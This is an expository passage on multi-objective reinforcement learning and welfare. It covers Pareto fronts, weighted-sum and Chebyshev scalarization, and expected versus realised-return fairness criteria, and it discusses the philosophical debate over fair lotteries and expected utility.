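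Slack can also add up if the agent applies it in every state, as in the value iteration above. With $\gamma=0.9$, a slack of 0.1 at each step can reduce the first objective's value by a total of 1. To keep the total loss below $\delta$, the designer can allow a slack of $(1-\gamma)\delta$ in each state.

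## What does Pareto dominance settle, and what does it leave open?

A designer who can't say which objective comes first can still rule out any policy that another policy dominates. The remaining policies make up the Pareto front. In the delivery example, the fair coin dominates c, but a and b are both on the front. Dominance doesn't rank pairs like a and b, so it can't be represented by giving each policy a single number.

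### Representing dominance with many weighted sums

A whole family of weighted sums can do what one number can't. Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ on every objective exactly when

$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi')\quad\text{for all non-negative weights } w.$$

If $\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi'$ on every objective, its weighted sum is at least as high under all non-negative weights. The converse follows from putting all the weight on one objective at a time. Similarly, $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ exactly when its weighted sum is higher under all strictly positive weights. The coin has a higher weighted sum than c under any such weights, but the ranking of a and b reverses when the larger weight moves from A to B.

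Economists have studied the same idea for lotteries in general. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann showed that someone who leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked may still have a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery they prefer. But a higher expected value need not mean that they prefer the lottery. For dominance, the total $J_A+J_B$ is such a function. It correctly puts the coin above c, but it also puts a above c, a pair that dominance leaves unranked. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok replaced the single function with a set. If preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and the version of continuity that concerns limits, one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. For dominance,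 the set needs only one function per objective.

A designer who knows something about the weights can rule some out and rank more pairs. If a delivery to A matters at least as much as one to B, only weights with $w_A\ge w_B$ count, and a ranks above both b and c.

### Which weights find a point on the front?

As noted earlier, if the agent may randomise, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Grand-Clément proves this with linear programming. Let $J^*$ be a point on the front. No attainable vector matches $J^*$ on every objective and has a higher total, so $J^*$ solves the problem of maximising $\sum_i J_i$ over the attainable vectors with $J_i\ge J_i^*$ for every $i$. The attainable set is a polytope, so this is a linear program. By duality, each constraint has a price $\lambda_i\ge 0$ such that $J^*$ also maximises

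$$\sum_i (1+\lambda_i)\,J_i$$

over all attainable vectors, without the constraints. Every weight is at least 1.

The proof depends on the attainable set having flat sides. On a quarter disc with its round edge facing outwards, the point (0, 1) is on the Pareto front, but the only non-negative weights that select it give the first objective zero weight. The attainable set can have curved sides when the parties disagree about what actions do, and Grand-Clément then guarantees only that the weights are non-negative, so some may be zero.

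Conversely, strictly positive weights never select a dominated policy, but a weight of zero can. If the robot could serve A fully and still give B 0.2, a weight of zero on B would tie this with plain a. Max-min can also select a dominated policy. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the first party can get at most 1, so max-min ties (1, 1) with (1, 2). At least one of the policies that max-min ranks first is always undominated, and the designer can find one by choosing the policy with the highest total among them.

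### Policies that no weights find

An undominated policy is called unsupported if no non-negative weights select it, as with c when the robot must choose deterministically. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2008 paper by Peter Vamplew and three co-authors for this limit on weighted sums in reinforcement learning. The theorem above implies that each unsupported policy is dominated by some randomised policy, as c is by the coin.

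Ding and colleagues' test problem, Space Traders, has several unsupported points. A ship flies from planet A to planet B with a cargo and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow, safe indirect route, a faster direct route that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time and succeeds 85% of the time. The objectives are the probability of success and the expected time. Five of the nine deterministic policies are undominated. In the last column of the table, the weight on time is 1.

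| Outward leg, return leg | Success | Expected time | Weights on success that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| teleport, teleport | 0.7225 | 0 | below 66.7 |
| direct, teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 | none |
| teleport, indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 | 66.7 to 90 |
| direct, indirect | 0.9 | 14.5 | none |
| indirect, indirect | 1 | 22 | above 90 |

Suppose the designer wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. The fastest such deterministic policy is direct then indirect, which no choice of weights selects. A randomised policy can be faster. If the ship teleports on the outward leg with probability 0.8, otherwise goes indirectly, and always returns indirectly, it succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units of time on average.

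Weighted sums do worst when the deterministic front curves inwards along its whole length. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that they then find only the front's two endpoints, and warns against relying on them when the front's shape is unknown.

Another option is Chebyshev scalarization, which measures how far each objective falls short of its best attainable value, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and minimises the largest. With equal weights in the delivery example, the largest shortfall is 1 for a and b but 0.6 for c, so c wins among the deterministic options. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three undominated decision rules. Weighted sums find two of them, while a version of Chebyshev scalarization with a tie-break finds all three.

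This advantage may not hold when an agent has to learn the policy. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared Chebyshev scalarization with weighted sums in small discrete environments. Each did better in one of the two experiments. Both often lost good solutions during training, and many different weights led to the same solution.

### Why value-based learning misses the right policy

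To use Q-learning with a nonlinear objective, researchers usually estimate a vector of values for each action and apply the objective to these vectors in each state. When Ding and colleagues tested this on Space Traders with the 88% threshold, only one of 20 training runs ended with the best deterministic policy. Thirteen ended with a dominated policy, indirect then direct, which succeeds 90% of the time, as the best policy does, but takes 19.9 units instead of 14.5.

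This happens because the agent decides leg by leg. Once the ship is at planet B, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which is above the 88% threshold, and it is faster than the indirect route. The agent therefore returns directly, whichever route it took to B. But the threshold applies to the whole trip, including the runs in which the ship never reached B. If the return leg is always direct, the overall probability of success stays above 88% only if the outward leg is indirect.

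Noise makes matters worse, because a small error in an estimate can push an action across the threshold. Ding and colleagues reduced the noise by gradually shrinking the learning rate to zero. The standard algorithm then settled on indirect then direct in all 20 runs. They also tried three changes to the set-up:

| Method | Correct runs out of 20, constant learning rate | Correct runs out of 20, shrinking learning rate | Limitation |
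|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 | 0 | judges each leg separately |
| Penalty of 1 for a failed trip | 10 | 20 | 0 of 20 after adding one intermediate state, with a constant rate |
| Estimates of returns in runs that miss the current state | 15 | 20 | 0 of 20 after swapping the two legs' time costs, with either rate |
| Choosing a complete policy before departure | 14 | 20 | the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states |

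Choosing a complete policy in advance removes the decisions at each leg, so its six failures with a constant learning rate are due to noise alone. These results come from one tiny problem and one kind of objective. Larger problems would probably be harder, because an agent that approximates its values with a neural network has another source of error.

### Computing the front

When the environment is known, an algorithm can avoid these errors by moving from corner to corner along the surface of the polytope. With ten states and four actions, each corner has at most 30 neighbours, one for each way of changing the action in a single state. For long-run average costs, Luo and Pappas also show how to reach any point between two neighbouring corners. The agent randomises only in the state where the two policies differ, but the probabilities must account for how often each policy returns to that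 state. Suppose the first policy spends half its time there and the second a tenth. To reach the midpoint between their average costs, the agent must pick the first policy's action on 5/6 of its visits, because it takes five times as long, on average, to return after picking the second policy's action.

The edge between two neighbouring undominated corners can lie off the front, although Luo and Pappas state that it always lies on it. Suppose the delivery robot's third option gave (0.8, 0.8) instead of (0.4, 0.4). All three options would be undominated, and any two would be neighbours, since the robot makes only one choice. But an even mixture of a and b gives (0.5, 0.5), which the third option dominates. An edge is on the front if some strictly positive weights make both of its ends optimal, so an algorithm has to check this before keeping the edge.

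Luo and Pappas's worked case avoids the problem because it has two objectives and a natural order of policies. A sensor decides when to transmit its estimate to a receiver over an unreliable channel, and the aim is to minimise both the average error and the transmission rate. Each corner of the front is a threshold policy, which transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update. Raising or lowering the threshold by one step gives the neighbouring corners, so Luo and Pappas can trace the front without solving any decision problems. Searching by weights would waste effort because many weights lead to the same corner. For example, when 30% of transmissions get through and average error has weight 1, one corner is optimal for every weight on the transmission rate between 108.7 and 178.1.

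Luo and Pappas prove that the best policy under a nonlinear score of $K$ objectives mixes at most $K$ deterministic policies. This follows from the same geometry. If a score always improves when one objective improves and the rest stay fixed, a dominated policy can't be best. The best point is therefore on the front, which puts it on a face of the polytope with at most $K-1$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on a face with $d$ dimensions is a mixture of at most $d+1$ of its corners. In the sensor problem, Luo and Pappas add a penalty that rises steeply once the transmission rate passes about 0.6. The best policy is then partway along an edge and mixes two threshold policies.

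The size of the front depends heavily on whether the agent may randomise. Suppose a robot hands out ten parcels one at a time, each to either A or B, and the parcels are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 to whoever receives them. The robot has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ deterministic policies. The two returns always add up to 1,023, so no policy dominates another and all of them are on the deterministic front. With randomised policies, the front is a single line segment with two corners. If the parcels are worth different amounts to A and B, the front can have more corners, but no more than eleven. As the weight on A's return rises, parcels switch from B to A, starting with those worth the most to A relative to B, and each of the ten switches adds at most one corner to the initial one.

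### Dominance for people who get only one run

These comparisons use expected returns, which may be the wrong basis for someone who will experience only one outcome. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with five imaginary vaccines that have random scores for safety and effectiveness. The third vaccine's averages, 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, dominate those of the other four, including the first vaccine's 3.7 and 1.85. But on safety, the third has a 20% chance of scoring 1, while the first never scores below 2. A patient anxious to avoid severe side effects might reasonably choose the first.

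Hayes and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions. Let $F_X(v)$ be the probability that both returns under policy $X$ are at or below the levels in $v$. In their test, $X$ dominates $Y$ if $F_X(v)\le F_Y(v)$ for every $v$, with strict inequality for at least one. The first and third vaccines are both undominated. In simulation, an algorithm that counted how often each vaccine produced each pair of scores identified these two after about 120,000 trials.

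They present the test as valid for anyone whose utility rises with each return, but their proof covers only two objectives and requires that having more of one never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. Expected Nash welfare violates this requirement, because a delivery to A adds more to the product when B has one too. Compare a fair coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with one between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Under the test, the first dominates the second because it never leaves both people with nothing, but expected Nash welfare is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

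Hayes and colleagues also give a second test, based on the probability of getting a return vector that dominates $v$, and treat it as equivalent to the first. It doesn't rank these two coin flips, since only the second can return a vector that dominates (0.5, 0.5). In the vaccine example the error doesn't change the result, because the three rejected vaccines are worse than the first for every increasing utility.

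### Choosing from the front

Someone still has to pick a policy from the Pareto front. In the delivery example, dominance rules out every policy that ever uses c. The remaining policies range from always serving A to always serving B, and dominance does not rank the fair coin above a policy that never visits B. Choosing among them requires deciding how much of one person's return to give up for the other's. The designer can express that judgment by setting weights, using a rule such as Gini welfare, or choosing a policy directly.

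*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes two situations in which it makes sense to compute a set of policies first and choose among them later. In one, the weights on the objectives become known only after planning. For example, a public transport operator might trade off travel time against pollution when the price of pollution credits changes daily and replanning each time would take too long. The operator can compute a suitable policy for every possible price in advance and look up the right one each morning.

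In the other case, nobody can state the weights at all. For example, a new train line might spoil a view, and committee members might disagree about how much the view is worth. People often find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put weights on hypothetical trade-offs, so the planner can present the alternatives and let the committee decide.

The Pareto front isn't always the right set to present. Roijers and colleagues argue that the designer should first ask what is known about the eventual choice. If the transport operator will use a price to combine the objectives into a weighted sum, the corners of the front are enough. In the parcel example with equal values, the designer then needs to store only two policies instead of 1,024. A committee that insists on a deterministic policy and has no fixed exchange rate might want any of the 1,024, so it would have to narrow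 its preferences before the list was of much use.

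## Should welfare be computed on expected or on realised returns?

A designer who uses Nash welfare to pick a policy from the Pareto front also has to decide when to apply it. Let $Z$ be the return vector of a single run, so that $J(\pi)$ is the average of $Z$ over all runs of the policy, and let $W$ be the welfare function. There are three places to apply $W$:

- Welfare of expected returns, $W(\mathbb{E}[Z])$, averages each party's return over runs and then applies $W$.
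- Expected welfare, $\mathbb{E}[W(Z)]$, applies $W$ to the returns of each run and then averages.
- Per-step welfare, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, W(r_t)\big]$, applies $W$ to the reward vector $r_t$ at every step, adds up the results and then averages.

The usual abbreviations are SER for the welfare of expected returns and ESR for the expected welfare of realised returns. Mertens and colleagues call per-step welfare RSR. If $W$ is a weighted sum, all three are equal.

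From here on, Nash welfare means the geometric mean, $\sqrt{Z_A Z_B}$, not the product. This choice doesn't affect rankings by the welfare of expected returns, because taking a square root preserves order, but it can change rankings by expected welfare. For example, a certain return of (0.6, 0.6) has a higher expected geometric mean than a fair coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0), at 0.6 versus 0.5, but a lower expected product, at 0.36 versus 0.5.

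### Why averaging first gives the higher number

The geometric mean is concave, so its graph never rises above any of its tangent planes. Take the tangent plane at $J$, with slope $s$. For every possible return vector $z$,

$$W(z)\le W(J)+s\cdot(z-J).$$

Now average over runs. The last term disappears because the average of $Z$ is $J$, which leaves Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[W(Z)]\le W(\mathbb{E}[Z]).$$

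The product is not concave, so it can violate this inequality. In the coin flip between (1, 1) and (0, 0), the average product is 0.5, while the product of the averages is 0.25.

Per-step welfare is lower still, or equal, if $W$ is the geometric mean, the minimum or a Gini function. Each of these is concave and doubles when everyone's return doubles, so $W(x+y)\ge W(x)+W(y)$. Adding up returns before applying $W$ therefore never gives a lower total than applying $W$ at each step and adding the results.

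### The delivery example again

Tossing a fair coin between a and b gives expected returns with a Nash welfare of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for c. But the coin toss has an expected Nash welfare of 0, as noted earlier, while a policy that picks c with probability $p_c$ has an expected Nash welfare of $0.4\,p_c$. A robot maximising expected Nash welfare should therefore always pick c.

Yet both people expect more from the coin than from c, so both would vote for the coin if asked before the robot chose. A designer who maximises expected Nash welfare would overrule them, even if c gave each of them only 0.01. A designer who maximises expected Gini welfare would overrule them in fewer cases. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the coin scores 1/3, so this designer overrules a unanimous vote only if c gives each person between 1/3 and 0.5.

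Suppose now that the robot makes two deliveries, without discounting.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare | Per-step welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c both times | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| a fair coin before each delivery | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| one fair coin, then the same person twice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Serving A and then B leaves both people with 1 in every run, but someone gets nothing at each step, so per-step welfare is 0. Choosing c both times gives higher per-step welfare but leaves everyone worse off in every run. Computing welfare per step makes sense only if a later step can't make up for an earlier one. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one hard crash.

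### What each criterion requires of an algorithm

Per-step welfare is the easiest to optimise because $W(r_t)$ depends only on the current state and action and is therefore an ordinary Markov reward.

Standard algorithms for such rewards rely on the Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\max_x\Big(R(s,x)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big),$$

which sets the value of a state equal to the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The equation can ignore rewards from the past because they add the same amount to every option. Under expected welfare they don't. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, consider a choice between rewards of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). With no earlier rewards, (4, 4) has the highest Nash welfare. If the first party already has 2, the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9). Their products are 11, 24 and 27, so (1, 9) is now best.

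*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a financial example. Before the 2008 crash, many bankers had a guaranteed salary and a bonus that depended on their investment returns. A banker who was already losing money could earn a bonus only by taking bigger risks. Hayes and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation by simulating runs to the end and applying the utility function to past and future returns together.

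The other remedy described earlier is to add each party's running total to the state and reward the agent for each increase in welfare. With discounting, the state must also include the current discount factor. An optimal policy then doesn't need to randomise. But Kim and colleagues point out that the running totals usually make the state space continuous, even if the original problem was finite. For expected Nash welfare, finding even an approximately optimal policy can be intractable, for reasons given in a later section.

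Welfare of expected returns, as shown earlier, needs randomising instead of memory. Mertens and colleagues state that an agent needs the running totals under this criterion too, but that is true only if it may not randomise. (In a task of fixed length, the policy may also need to know how much time is left.)

The Bellman equation still fails because the value of a delivery to A depends on what A receives in other situations, as in the earlier example with two possible starting points. An algorithm therefore has to choose the action probabilities in all states together. If $W$ is concave, standard convex optimisation can do this by maximising a concave function over the occupancy polytope.

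### The dispute over fairness

Fan and colleagues chose expected welfare because they did not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and balanced only on average. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) instead claim that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment.

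Nonlinearity explains why the criteria differ, but not which of them is fair. A better argument for Siddique and colleagues' side is that expected welfare can be indifferent to systematic favoritism. Suppose the robot's only options are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Both have a Nash welfare of 2, so expected Nash welfare ties all policies, including one that favors A in every run forever. Welfare of expected returns selects the fair coin, with an expected return of 2.5 for each person. On the other hand, Fan and colleagues are right that the coin still leaves one person with a quarter of what the other gets, every time. Each criterion misses a kind of unfairness that the other detects. (The next section takes up the philosophical argument about whether a fair lottery is worth anything in itself.)

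Siddique and colleagues' own method also optimises the criterion they reject. They take an agent that has already learned to maximise total reward and adjust its action probabilities towards higher Gini welfare, without retraining it. They score actions using the running totals and welfare increases described above. These increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so their average is expected welfare minus a constant. They nevertheless conclude that maximising this average also maximises the welfare of expected returns. The delivery example is a counterexample, because with Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, their reward gives the coin 1/3 and c 0.4, so it favours c, while the objective they state gives the coin 0.5.

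Their experiments don't settle the dispute. They train for expected welfare but measure the welfare of expected returns, because they average the return vectors over runs before applying the Gini function. In a simulated harvest of four crops, the adjustment raised the total reward of an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, from 700 to 804, but raised the lowest crop's return only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained on Gini welfare from the start reached 52 for the lowest crop, with a total of 483.

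### How many rounds bring the two criteria together?

Mertens and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues recommend expected welfare for policies that run once and welfare of expected returns for policies that run many times. Expected welfare suits a government that builds an offshore wind farm once, or a patient who may have only one chance at a treatment. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably care about its average power consumption and speed, so it can use the welfare of expected returns.

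The delivery example shows how many runs count as "many". Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin between A and B in each of $N$ rounds, and that the two people care about their average return per round. If A wins $K$ of the tosses, Nash welfare is $\sqrt{(K/N)(1-K/N)}$. Its expected value is:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Nash welfare of the coin | 0 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.404 | 0.472 | 0.497 |

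Choosing c in every round gives 0.4, so the coin overtakes it at four rounds. After that, the coin's score approaches 0.5, with a gap of about $1/(4N)$ after N rounds. A better compromise takes more rounds to beat. If c gave each person 0.49, the coin would need 26. Mertens and colleagues mention effects that build up over roughly three runs of a policy, which is too few for the long-run average to be a good guide.

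A robot with memory can reach 0.5 after two rounds by alternating between A and B, without waiting for chance outcomes to average out.

Computing welfare on expected returns assumes that the same people take part in every round and that a good round makes up for a bad one. A hospital may use a treatment policy thousands of times, but each patient goes through it once, so good outcomes for other patients do not compensate a patient who has a bad one.

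### Using both levels at once

Kim and colleagues combine the two criteria in an objective of the form

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(Z)]\big).$$

The function $F$ turns the returns of each run into one or more utilities, and $G$ combines the averages of these utilities over runs. If $F$ leaves the returns unchanged, the objective is the welfare of expected returns. If $G$ is a sum, the objective is expected welfare. If both are nonlinear, the objective can penalise imbalance within a run as well as across runs, and the best policy may need memory and randomisation.

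One family of such objectives has a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Apart from constants, $F$ raises each return to the power $\alpha$ and $G$ adds up the average utilities raised to the power $1-\alpha$, with logarithms replacing the power 0. At $\alpha=0$ this is expected Nash welfare in logarithmic form, and at $\alpha=1$ it is essentially Nash welfare of expected returns. In the choice between (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), a fair coin between the two unequal options beats the compromise when

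$$\tfrac12\,(9^\alpha+1)>4^\alpha,$$

which is true exactly when $\alpha$ is above 0.5. So in this example the blend never produces an intermediate policy. It switches from the compromise to the coin.

AETDICE learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. It adds the running totals and the time to the state and uses the increases in $F$ as rewards. The averages inside $G$ are then linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem, so a concave $G$ again leads to convex optimisation. The algorithm estimates how much more or less often the best policy would visit each recorded situation than the recorded runs do, and uses these estimates as weights when training the agent to imitate the recorded actions. The recordings therefore have to cover the relevant combinations of state and running totals, which is a stricter requirement than covering the states alone.

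Kim and colleagues compared expected welfare, welfare of expected returns and blends of the two on a simulated taxi that has 50 steps to serve two groups of passengers. With expected welfare, the taxi served both groups in every run. With welfare of expected returns, it served only one group per run, chosen at random. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave a mixture of these behaviours, and one-group runs became more common as $\alpha$ rose. In one comparison, the taxi had already served group 1 three times by step 25. It then turned to group 2 under expected welfare, stayed with group 1 under welfare of expected returns, and chose at random under a blend with $\alpha=0.45$.

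Another experiment used a function $F$ that rewards specialising, on a simulated four-legged robot that can move in two perpendicular directions. With a concave $G$, the robot went in one direction in 67% of runs and in the other in 33%, whereas with a plain sum for $G$ it always went the same way. But on the plain-sum objective, optimising an ordinary reward for the second direction alone scored 1,221, compared with 1,067 for AETDICE and 1,251 for an adaptation of a standard offline algorithm, so the nonlinear methods gained little or nothing.

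### Choosing a timescale

Mertens and colleagues argue that choosing a criterion means choosing a timescale, and that some problems have several timescales at once. They return to the three employees who handle toxic substances. A high dose in one day can cause immediate harm, so per-step welfare suits daily exposure. Exposure over longer periods matters too, and here expected welfare suits the total over a month, while the welfare of expected returns suits the average over many months. In each case, an employee's welfare follows an S-shaped curve that drops from almost 1 to almost 0 around a limit, which is 25 for a day and 400 for a month. The designer then adds up the three employees' welfare.

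Training on per-step welfare kept the employees on the tasks that match their skills. Their average doses were all below the daily limit, but over 30 days the first employee received about 525, well above the monthly limit. Training on expected welfare rotated the tasks, which kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, though doses sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Training on the welfare of expected returns protected the two most skilled employees and gave the third much of the most toxic work.

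The difference between the last two schedules probably comes from the training rather than the criteria. Without the random noise, equal doses come to about 406 a month and give a total welfare of 1.41. Always giving the third employee the most toxic task gives 1.98, because the welfare curve is S-shaped and extra exposure reduces welfare very little once someone is far past the limit. The noise is small compared with a month's dose, so the ranking is the same whether the designer averages before or after applying the welfare function. The balanced rotation was therefore not the best policy for expected welfare either. Mertens and colleagues ran only three seeds and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

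To cover all three timescales, they multiplied the three welfare scores and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a policy. The resulting policy gave the third employee the most toxic task even more often. They conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which they might not have seen by looking at a single timescale. Their combined objective also fits Kim and colleagues' formula if per-step welfare counts as an extra objective. But the S-shaped curves make $G$ non-concave, so the convex optimisation behind AETDICE would not apply.

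## Why does fairness of chances conflict with expected utility?

As noted earlier, Nash, Gini and max-min welfare of expected returns break independence by ranking a fair coin toss between a and b above both a and b. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) defended preferences like this one and objected to the independence axiom for groups. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both citizens a chance.

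Write a for giving the good to A and b for giving it to B. The conflict takes four steps:

1. $a \sim b$, because neither citizen has a stronger claim.
2. $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b \sim \tfrac12 b+\tfrac12 b$, by independence, after mixing both sides equally with b.
3. $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12 b = b$, because a toss between b and b always gives b.
4. $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b \sim b \sim a$, by transitivity.

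Diamond's judgment is that $\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b \succ a$, which contradicts the last line.

The conflict remains even if the tie in step 1 is only approximate. If a has utility 1 and b has utility 0.99, the coin has expected utility 0.995, which is less than a's. Someone who would accept a small loss for the sake of a fair toss still ranks the coin above both options, but the coin's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed both.

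Weakening independence a little doesn't remove the conflict either. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that Diamond's preference violates State Dominance, a much weaker principle which requires two options to be equally good if their outcomes are equally good however chance turns out. The coin toss gives the good to A on heads and to B on tails. Each outcome is as good as a, so State Dominance requires the toss to be as good as a, but Diamond prefers the toss.

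Some reasons for using lotteries are compatible with expected utility. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because a lottery guards against partiality and oppression. Expected utility can accommodate this reason, since a lottery makes corrupt outcomes less likely. The judge's other reason was that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing. This is Diamond's reason, and it applies even if the person deciding is impartial.

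Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preference by suggesting that chances are valuable in themselves and have diminishing marginal value, so that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as a certainty of it. If a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt p$, for example, the two people's chances in the toss are together worth $2\sqrt{0.5}\approx 1.41$, while giving the good to A is worth 1.

### After the coin lands

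The best-known argument against Diamond's preference concerns what to do after the randomization. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. Suppose the coin selects her daughter. The mother ranked giving her daughter the treat below tossing a coin, so the same preference now seems to recommend tossing again, and again after that.

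A robot that tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets a delivery never delivers if it recomputes the Nash welfare of expected returns after every toss. Once the coin has landed, delivering to the winner scores 0, because the other person gets nothing. If each toss takes one time step, tossing again and then delivering scores $0.5\gamma$, so the robot always tosses again.

One response is to accept that preferences change when the coin lands. Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate a problem this can cause with a three-person example. The decision-maker can give one unit of a good to R, or toss a coin between B and G, which leaves slightly less than a unit for the winner. The decision-maker prefers the toss because it spreads the chances over two people. But once the coin has landed, giving R the whole unit is better than giving the winner slightly less. A decision-maker who doesn't look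 ahead therefore tosses the coin and then ignores the result. One who does look ahead skips the toss and gives the good to R immediately, so in neither case does a lottery decide who gets the good.

Another response is for the agent to commit to the plan it chooses at the start, even if it would choose differently when planning afresh from a later state. This is easy if the designer computes the policy once, since the agent just follows the original action probabilities, but harder if the agent replans at every step, because each new plan would treat the current state as the start.

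The mother can also let past risks count. She can tell her son that he had his chance. Epstein and Segal turn this answer into a rule. Let $q$ be what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and let $r$ and $s$ be two options that are still available. After the toss, the group's ranking $\succsim^*$ should satisfy

$$r \succsim^* s \iff \tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 r \ \succsim\ \tfrac12 q+\tfrac12 s,$$

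so that it ranks the remaining options by the complete plans to which they belong. Suppose that the coin favored the daughter and the mother would have accepted the opposite result. Tossing again now gives her son an overall chance of 3/4 and her daughter 1/4, which is less fair than stopping. Bradley and Stefánsson make the same calculation. It depends on what the mother would have done if the coin had favored her son, because tossing again after either result keeps the chances equal. But in that case the second toss gains nothing.

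When welfare is the product of two utilities, the rule gives the updated welfare function

$$W^*(u_A,u_B)=u_Au_B+q_B\,u_A+q_A\,u_B,$$

apart from constants. If the coin has favored A and B would otherwise have received the good, then $q=(0,1)$. Delivering to A scores 1 and tossing again scores 0.75, so the robot delivers.

Epstein and Segal also apply the rule to a case with health and money. One indivisible unit of health is worth 10 to whoever gets it. There are also two units of money, and having 0, 1 or 2 of them is worth 0, 2 or 3 to either person. The best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. After A wins the toss, giving all the money to B scores higher under the original product, with $10\times3=30$ against $12\times2=24$ for the original plan. Under the updated function, $u_Au_B+12u_A+2u_B$, the original plan scores 172 and the alternative 156.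 A gets the larger weight because A would have done badly if the coin had landed the other way.

An agent that replans with this rule has to know what each person has received and what each would have received if chance had turned out differently, along with the probabilities of those alternatives. Running totals record what each person has received, but the realised history doesn't contain the alternatives or their probabilities, so the agent also needs a model of the environment.

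Machina's general reply to arguments from inconsistency is that they assume consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes him as saying that this principle is essentially the separability his side already rejects, applied over time. He is right that the mother's problem can't refute someone who thinks that past chances matter. But the problem does make independence harder to reject, since anyone who keeps consequentialism has to choose between inconsistency and giving up the fair toss.

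### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies

Harsanyi asked in the subtitle of a 1975 reply whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". The argument against an exemption is that a coin toss for a good always leaves one person with it and the other with nothing. The loser can't use a chance that has gone, and the toss can't produce a better result than those available without it.

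Harsanyi also argued that even if lotteries were valuable, artificial ones would be unnecessary, because accidents of birth and life history already give everyone a chance. He saw no reason why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". If a second lottery improves fairness, it would seem that society should randomly redistribute people's genes, which hardly anyone would accept.

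Epstein and Segal reply that past risks count here too. Viewed from before birth, people have already been through a natural lottery for the best genes, so they no longer have equal claims to them, and redistributing the genes would be worse. Citing Sen, they add that a utilitarian would be indifferent to the redistribution. They give forced organ exchange as a similar example. If someone's organ fails and transplants are free of risk and cost, a utilitarian is indifferent between leaving that person with the failed organ and forcing a randomly chosen person to swap, while someone who counts past risks opposes the swap.

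This defence succeeds by making the answer depend on the time from which chances are measured. Suppose that one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye colour. Measured from before birth, a rule of drafting the green-eyed person gives both the same chance of staying home, but after birth it gives that person none. Epstein and Segal's axioms support a coin toss only if society is indifferent about which person to draft, and they don't settle whether it is indifferent or when to start measuring. A robot's designer must also choose a starting time. If fairness is measured from before anyone knew who would live near the depot, always serving the nearest person may already count as a fair lottery.

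The philosopher John Broome defended expected utility differently, by including unfairness in the description of the outcome. "A gets the good after a fair toss" and "A gets the good without one" are then different outcomes, so the coin toss is no longer a mixture of a and b. If the fair outcome is better, ranking the toss above both a and b doesn't violate expected utility. This is a plausible account of what the loser cares about, since being passed over without a chance is something that happens to them.

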